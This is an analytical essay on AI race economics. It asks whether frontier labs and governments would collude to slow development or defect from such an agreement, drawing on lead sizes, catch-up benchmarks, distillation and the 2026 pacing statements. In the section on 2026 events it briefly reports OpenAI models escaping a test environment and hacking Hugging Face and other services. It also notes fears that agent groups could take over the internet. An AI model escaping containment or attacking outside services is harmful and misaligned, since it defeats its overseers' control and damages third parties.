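Davidson argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because extra labor has already made progress about twice as fast. But a limit could still be close. In the example with σ = 0.5, progress can never become more than twice as fast, so a 1.7-fold speed-up would already be near the limit. Another doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power would be strong evidence against a limit that low.

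*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible shortages, including of chips for training new models and of human labor for the parts of research that AI can't do. If the steps of a project must be done in sequence and people still have to do a tenth of the original work, even infinitely fast AI could make the project only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a developer run more AI researchers, from greater capability, which is needed to shrink the share of tasks that humans have to do.

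Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can last three months or more, which is as long as the lead in the example above. Davidson suggested in his 2023 talk that researchers who had made training 10,000 times as efficient could stop after one month instead of three and still have a 3,333-fold improvement. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

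AI research could still be fast despite a bottleneck. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that. But a bottleneck in computing power would make secret defection harder, because a company or state that wanted to break away would need a great many chips as well as good ideas, and rivals can notice chips more easily.

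### What three months would be worth

Software progress partly substitutes for chips, so a lead can be measured as the extra computing power a follower would need to cancel it. Davidson cited an Epoch AI estimate that better training algorithms had raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year over the previous decade. At that rate, a follower three months behind needs about 26% more computing power than the leader to train an equally good model.

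| Speed of software progress | Three months' lead, at the old pace | Extra computing power a follower would need |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 26% |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 58% |
| Three times as fast | 9 months | 100% |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 900% |

These figures count only improvements in training algorithms. Davidson thought other software improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, might matter as much. If so, the follower would need 2.5 times the leader's computing power when progress is twice as fast as before, and 100 times as much when it is ten times as fast.

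At something like Anthropic's current speed, then, a three-month lead is valuable but a well-equipped rival could offset it, while at ten times the old pace few followers could do so. The same table also shows the gain from secretly breaking an agreement to hold back, if the rivals take three months to notice and then go just as fast.

Even a large technical lead may not justify defecting if it lasts only three months. In the earlier worked example, colluding was worth 100 and the larger prize was worth 200 a year. Holding that prize for three months would be worth 45 today, and the first year's gain from cheating would bring the total to 65. A defector would need to hold the prize for more than five months to come out ahead. A three-month lead therefore justifies defecting only if its holder can use it to gain something lasting, such as control over its rivals.

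### From a technical lead to dominance

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu). Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 forum post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that such an advantage doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities. It depends on how much technology changes during the lead. A country thirty years ahead of its neighbors during the Industrial Revolution might have been able to conquer them. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would span the same amount of change, and if it advances a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months would.

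This is a serious problem for the view that gradual progress keeps accommodation safe, because progress can be smooth and still very fast. The historical comparison is less convincing. Britain was decades ahead of most of Europe in industry for part of the nineteenth century. It controlled the seas and conquered much territory elsewhere, but it never dominated the other major European powers. A country thirty years ahead would also have had thirty years to build ships, guns and factories, while a country four months ahead in AI might have better weapon designs but no time to build the weapons.

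Davidson considers a more peaceful route in his 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* When economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But with AI and robots, an economy might grow faster as it gets larger, because it could build more of the machines that do its work and research. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one starts out twice as large as another, growing at 20% a year while the other grows at 10%. After four years, the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one, and the gap is widening fast.

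Nuclear weapons don't directly prevent this, because the leader never attacks anyone. A rival could threaten war to stop it, but would have to choose a moment when the leader had done nothing more alarming than grow for another year.

Whether AI would have this effect depends heavily on factories, energy and trade. If the smaller country can buy or copy the leader's machines, it doesn't have to rely only on its own resources to grow. The country with the best AI models also might not grow fastest. China manufactures far more than the United States, and might gain more once the feedback loop depends on making robots and chips. In their work on types of intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this kind of loop from one that runs through software alone. A single company could keep a software loop going in its data centers, but a loop that includes chip production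 would depend on an entire industrial economy.

#### Nuclear deterrence

A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power by force would have to prevent nearly all retaliation. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads that could reach the attacker's cities, and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

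The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI might enable a cyberattack that stopped every warhead at once by disabling the rival's command system. Better sensors might also expose hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and the rival could respond to early signs of an attack by dispersing its weapons or giving more commanders authority to fire. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would soon make leaders confident enough to risk such an attack.

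Even leaving nuclear weapons aside, a country much stronger than its opponent often can't get its way. In a forum post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States failed to do so in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its vastly greater power. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have violently resisted contact with only Stone Age technology. Modern states could easily conquer the island if they ignored the moral cost, so the example mostly applies to leaders with scruples, and a ruthless leader might need a much smaller advantage.

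#### Physical production and slow adoption

AI could perhaps design a missile defense in weeks, but somebody would still have to build the interceptors and satellites. Chan and colleagues say even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, partly because it takes time to run experiments and set up supply chains for specialized materials. A rival could use that time to copy the design, build more missiles or prepare sabotage.

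Organizations also take time to put new AI to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that human and organizational change will largely determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the leader in AI research may not be the first to benefit. For example, if the leader's army takes 24 months to field a new system and the army of a follower three months behind takes 20, the follower will field it a month earlier.

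The argument is weaker for uses that require few people and little equipment. A small team could use a new model for hacking on the day its training finished. AI research is another such use, so the lead in software might keep growing while the rest of society adapted slowly.

#### Chips and suppliers

No frontier AI power controls everything it needs. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and that the American lead over China rests mainly on better access to computing power. A leader with superb software could still run only as many AI workers as its chips allowed, and its growth would be limited if a supplier or government withheld new chips.

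This dependence is partly a strength for the United States, because it can restrict what its rivals buy. But a war over Taiwan could cut off the United States' own supply. AI might eventually help it build chip factories at home, but that would take much longer than improving software.

### A company's prospects and a state's

A company with a decisive lead in AI would still be subject to a government with an army and the power to seize its data centers. Goldstein describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. A company that wanted to dominate the world would have to defy or take over its own government before it could threaten other governments.

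A company might find it easier to take over the government than to fight it. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and that automation could reduce the number of officials whose help they would need to seize power. A company that ran the government's AI systems would be especially well placed to do this, but its leaders would have to hide their plans from employees, inspectors and rivals, any of whom could alert the authorities.

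For most companies, a more realistic reward for defecting is the chance to take most of the market for a while. That is much closer to the smaller prize in the worked example than to the larger one, but it may still be enough to break an agreement on the pace of development. Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that during a pause "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued could inherit the lead.

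Unlike a company, a state can requisition computing power, put AI to military use and keep its work secret by law. But a government may lack the expertise to run a frontier project. A country's lead over a foreign rival can also differ greatly from the gaps between its own companies. A three-month gap between two American companies doesn't show how far behind China is, which depends partly on how much Chinese developers can learn from American models. An American company that broke an agreement with its domestic competitors might therefore gain a great deal of business without changing the balance between the two countries.

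Under the earlier formula, a bid for the larger prize is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 4.4%. That chance is the probability of getting far ahead multiplied by the probability of turning the lead into dominance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defector has a 30% chance of getting far ahead. If a company with that lead has a 10% chance of escaping government control and becoming dominant, its overall chance is 3%, and it does better to keep colluding. If a state with that lead has a 30% chance of dominating its rivals, its overall chance is 9%, and it does better to defect, although a successful state would also have to survive its rivals' response. Two players with the same technical lead can therefore face opposite incentives, so an agreement that holds among companies could fail among their governments.

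## Measurements of how fast followers catch up

The view that accommodation will be stable depends on followers staying close behind the leader, and so far they have. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, three to eight months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are usually even closer to one another. But these figures cover only released models, and a company bidding for dominance might not release its best one.

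### The size of the gaps

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, giving models more credit for doing well on benchmarks estimated to be harder. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a week later, scored 158. The margins of error were several times larger than the difference, so the index couldn't show which company was ahead.

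The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This method favors the followers, because it counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins at least 5% of statistical comparisons. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the gap grew to six months. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so this comparison overlaps with the one between countries.

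Other reports give the gap as a percentage. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford University said the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In May 2023, the gap was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3%, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

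The percentage gap between two test scores can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose the leader's odds of solving any given task are always ten times the follower's. On a test where the leader solves half the tasks, the follower solves 9%. When both have improved enough for the leader to solve 99%, the follower solves 91%. The gap has fallen from 41 points to 8, but the follower's relative ability hasn't changed. A figure of 3% therefore doesn't tell us how long a follower would need to draw level.

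### Why evaluators disagree

Developers tend to choose tests on which their own models do well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, the model was about eight months behind. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5, released the same month, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

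GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the estimates can vary for a single model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science, mathematics and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, using both short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

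| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | At most 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | About 4 |
| All subjects (CAISI) | About 6 |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | Just under 7 |

The measured gap depends as much on the test as on who runs it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On an unpublished test that involved rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The science test is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers cannot train on the unpublished test's questions.

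The next Chinese flagship, Moonshot's Kimi K3, looked even closer to the frontier in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The blogger put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's score. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that in a joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

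Good benchmark results may also exaggerate how useful a model is. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well.

Whether the gap is shrinking also depends on the measure. AISI found that open models trailed by six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. But in October, the best open model was again six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI put the overall gap at four months in early 2026, slightly more than its earlier average of three. scaling01 finds that if past trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch AI's index. Together, these results fit a fairly steady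 lag better than rapid convergence or a growing lead.

### How followers catch up

Followers need far fewer resources to copy ideas than leaders need to discover them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months. A rough comparison suggests that DeepSeek needed about a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to persuade a follower to put in the effort.

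Copying still takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some move from the richest companies to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but many go the other way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff moves probably do more to keep the American companies level with one another than to help Chinese companies catch up.

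Theft could eliminate a follower's lag on one model, though the thief would still need the skill to build its successor. A stolen model kept for private use wouldn't appear in any ranking, so a country could be closer to the frontier than it appears from its published models.

Cheaper computing mainly helps followers that are well behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. But a follower trying to keep up with the frontier needs far more than one card. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI thinks export controls and China's difficulties in making chips will probably keep the gap between the United States and China from narrowing much over the next two or three years.

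Chinese open-weight developers may also have trouble raising money. Interconnects expected this to begin as early as late 2026 and to visibly affect their models three to nine months later.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how companies with little computing power might keep up. About four billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

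There is little evidence on how much computing power distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the amount a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to a 2.5-fold one. Distillation also works poorly when the new model is much smaller than the original. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition. A distilled copy nearly as large as the part of R1 that is active at any moment scored 73%, but the smallest copy scored 29%. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to train its model by trial and error.

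American companies have complained about distillation for some time. Google said one actor had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract the model's reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In September 2026, Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

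It is less clear how much distillation explains. Osmonbekov reports that analysts say it is not the only reason the gap has narrowed, and emphasizes how efficiently the Chinese companies use the computing power they have. scaling01 is confident that distillation accounts for some of their progress, but does not know how much.

scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. This would fit large-scale distillation, but followers may also improve faster because the leaders have shown them what to aim for, or because they train for well-known benchmarks. For the comparison, scaling01 also chose the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which might just have been lucky.

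How much followers rely on distillation matters for collusion because a leader can cut it off by no longer selling its best model, or by selling it only to customers it trusts. If distillation is the main way followers catch up, the short lags of recent years partly reflect the leaders' decision to sell access, and a company that defected to dominate its rivals would have good reason to stop selling it. Withholding the model would delay followers much less if they depend more on their own research and efficient engineering.

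### Does a short lag keep rivals loyal?

A lag of four to eight months limits what a defector can gain. In the earlier worked example, defecting for the smaller prize would be justified only by a lead of about six years, far longer than this lag. The larger prize would require a lead of just over five months, so the lag may be long enough to justify defecting for it.

A short lag also makes it risky for a leader to slow down. If the leader works at half its rival's speed, a three-month lead disappears in six months and a seven-month lead in 14. Leaders therefore have a strong reason to insist that everyone slow down together. But when companies are evenly matched, one can also take the lead by cheating only a little. Suppose two such companies agree to work at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other takes four months to notice, the cheater will by then be two months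 ahead, which is a large lead for an American AI company.

If American companies agreed to keep their prices high and Chinese followers did not join them, customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis judges the latest Chinese models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

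Entry by outsiders was the most common cause of collapse among the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied. Fast catch-up could therefore break up a price cartel even as it makes permanent dominance less likely. Fast catch-up supports collusion best when there are only a few capable followers and all of them belong to the agreement, as might be true of an understanding between the American and Chinese governments.

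### Unreleased models

Rankings date a model from its release, but its developer may have been using it for months. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but gave it only to selected organizations. On June 9 it released to the public Claude Fable 5, which has a similar estimated score. So Anthropic had roughly this level of ability for up to 15 weeks before the public did. A rival that matched Fable 5 within five months of its release would still be up to about eight and a half months behind Anthropic's first internal use of such a model.

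This delay doesn't necessarily add three and a half months to every gap. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and Chinese companies may also keep strong models to themselves. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which might make their lead over Chinese companies look about a month shorter than it is.

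Internal use of models matters most when a company is breaking an agreement on pace, which is also when it is hardest to measure. The company could use an unreleased model for AI research while its public products seemed to comply. Rivals would see an ordinary lag of a few months and might take the absence of new releases as evidence that the company was holding back.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

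When progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability, and measurements of hacking skill give an idea of how much larger. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks models' time horizons on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that these horizons doubled every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. METR's doubling time, for largely software tasks, is about 3.6 months.

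If the follower lags by six months and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every eight months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times (2^(6/8)) as long as the follower can. The table shows how this ratio grows as the doubling time falls, and how short the lag would have to become to keep the ratio at 1.7. The last row is hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lag | Lag that keeps the ratio at 1.7 |
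|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 | 3.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 2.7 months |
| 1.5 months | 16 | 1.1 months |

The followers' apparent catch-up in hacking may have left them no closer to the leader in ability, because the doubling time fell along with the lag. By the institute's own figures for open-weight models, a lag of six to ten months and a doubling time of eight months give the leader an advantage of 1.7 to 2.4 times. With a lag of four to seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the advantage is 1.8 to 2.8 times.

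The institute dated the faster trend from late 2024, however, so progress may already have been that fast in 2025, when the lag was longer. In that case, the leader's advantage was 2.4 to 4.4 times in 2025, and the open models have since narrowed the gap.

A ratio also doesn't show what the leader could do with its advantage. A model that can complete tasks three times as long may bring in more customers without threatening anyone. But if a successful attack requires 30 hours of reliable work, and the leader's model can manage 30 hours while the follower's manages ten, only the leader can carry it out. Kimi K3 failed completely to run its own code in the joint British and American test, which shows how an average lag of a few months can hide a much larger gap in one dangerous skill.

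### Signs that a leader is pulling away

Most published estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, so a sudden jump by the leader doesn't change them. scaling01 points out that Mythos Preview had no effect on this estimate for Kimi K3, because the Chinese model was much less capable. A better warning of such a jump would be how long the leader's newest level goes unmatched.

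scaling01 used past trends to forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Z.ai and Moonshot gave a date of late December 2026. If nobody had matched Mythos Preview by the summer of 2027, followers would be taking longer to catch up than the usual four to eight months.

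Rates of improvement could give an earlier warning. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese company, about 16. At those rates, the gap between them would grow by nearly nine points in a year, more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to about 18, so more than three-quarters of the apparent difference in rates depends on one model whose score is an estimate. Two or three more releases on the steeper trend would be much stronger evidence of a real difference.

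The best measurement would compare the leading companies' unreleased models. Outside evaluators could give these models the same unpublished tests every few months and record when employees first used each one. They could also measure how much computing power each company devotes to AI research and how much AI speeds up its researchers. METR's inspection of Anthropic covered some of this, but we can't judge how a twofold speed-up affects the balance of power without knowing whether rivals have achieved the same.

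Governments would also have to share the results. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. If evaluators also kept their measurements of capability secret, a government might know that its own companies were pulling ahead while its rivals still believed they were only a few months behind.

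## What AI companies and governments did in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would continue even if democracies slowed down. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's essay of September 12, which called on the industry to slow down voluntarily. The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within hours. Their statements, and the pauses and promises around them, are the closest AI rivals have come so far to a real test of restraint. Their value as a test depends on what each company gave up, whether its rivals could verify that, and what it could have gained by cheating.

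### Pauses before the promises

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reports that the company loosely modeled the idea on agreements limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was genuine. Anthropic gave up nothing by making it, since the company promised no action until others acted.

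In July, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement about pacing. They couldn't commit their employers to anything, but employees are the people most likely to notice and report a secret defection.

The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping some training for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, on hold after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's new monitoring system added about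 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass this cost on to customers.

OpenAI gave up more here than anyone did in the September statements, and it didn't ask its rivals to do the same. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm slows down alone if the danger is high enough. OpenAI's decision isn't evidence of collusion, because it had its own reasons to stop. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, and it carried on during the few weeks that OpenAI held back.

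### September 12

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet. The essay proposed three steps:

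- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did.

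According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to bring in evaluators and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

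None of the four named a speed, a starting date or a penalty. The incentive constraint applies only to promises specific enough to break, and Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing that a rival could measure, so it is hard to say what would have counted as defection by either of them.

The promise to admit evaluators was more specific. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. If they worked well, they could greatly reduce the gain from cheating. In the earlier example of two companies that agree to work at half speed, the company that cheated gained two months because its rival took four months to notice. If evaluators noticed after two weeks, it would gain only one week. A company could expel its evaluators before cheating, but that would warn everyone else.

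Evaluators can protect an agreement only if what they learn reaches the other members. But companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible compromise, in which companies would publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Evaluators from several organizations would check the figures. Rivals could then see whether a company had shifted computing power toward building its next model, but they wouldn't learn how the model worked.

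#### The objections of David Sacks

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve the regulated companies) or an "election-season psyop".

The history of cartels supports part of this suspicion. Cartels have often collapsed because outsiders entered the market, so a law that made every newcomer hire evaluators and wait for approval would protect the existing leaders, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to. Such a law could also make AI safer. It would be fair to judge the leaders' motives by whether they accepted rules that burdened them more than smaller competitors. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's later delay partly meet Sacks's challenge, since neither company waited for a law.

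Sacks also argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei largely concedes this in his essay, where he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But he hoped slowing down might add a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. He later estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, American companies could gain a year at most before falling behind, and perhaps only six months. So the plan depends heavily on the third step, unless export controls and limits on distillation widen the lead first.

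### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in the federal court for northern California. Huamani reports that they want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on September 12, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among very powerful companies.

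If such an agreement existed, the claim that it harmed consumers would be sound economics. A company that improves its product more slowly while charging the same price hurts its customers much as a price increase would. The European Commission treated the German carmakers' restraint on exhaust technology as a cartel even though they hadn't fixed prices. Unlike that restraint, an AI slowdown might also protect subscribers from a disaster, but that wouldn't compensate them if the companies used safety as a cover for spending less on research.

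Showing that there was an agreement will be harder. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public, so the main evidence is presumably what the four men published. Public statements can help rivals coordinate, but companies that face the same danger may also reach the same opinion separately. Berkowitz said at the time that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

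The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work. The companies had not commented on the suit the day after its filing. September coverage mentions no formal answer from them and no ruling, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

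Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to keep their statements vague, since lawyers will worry more about a timetable with agreed limits than about a post saying that a rival is right. But rivals can't check vague promises, so the threat of antitrust action may prevent the kind of agreement most likely to last.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

President Trump at first pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, but on September 29 he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

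Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But these measures don't limit how fast a company can go, so it would gain little by breaking them, and nothing that could lead to dominance. Their main value for pacing is that they put people inside each company who might later verify a real limit. They also include Meta, which was not among the four companies in the September exchange.

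The agreements between the United States and China require even less. At a summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

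An incident channel is worth having because it could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But it does not restrain either side's research, and neither side can see whether humans really control the other's military AI. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was equally modest. The superpowers soon followed it with a test ban, but they could detect each other's nuclear tests from a distance, whereas nobody can detect the purpose of a training run that way.

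Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills to restrain China in other ways. This combination gives China little reason to accept a speed limit. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected a freeze that would have left it behind, and in Stafford and Trager's model the laggard stops its research in exchange for technology. China might still accept if it came to fear an accident more than a permanent American lead.

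### What a speed limit would cost

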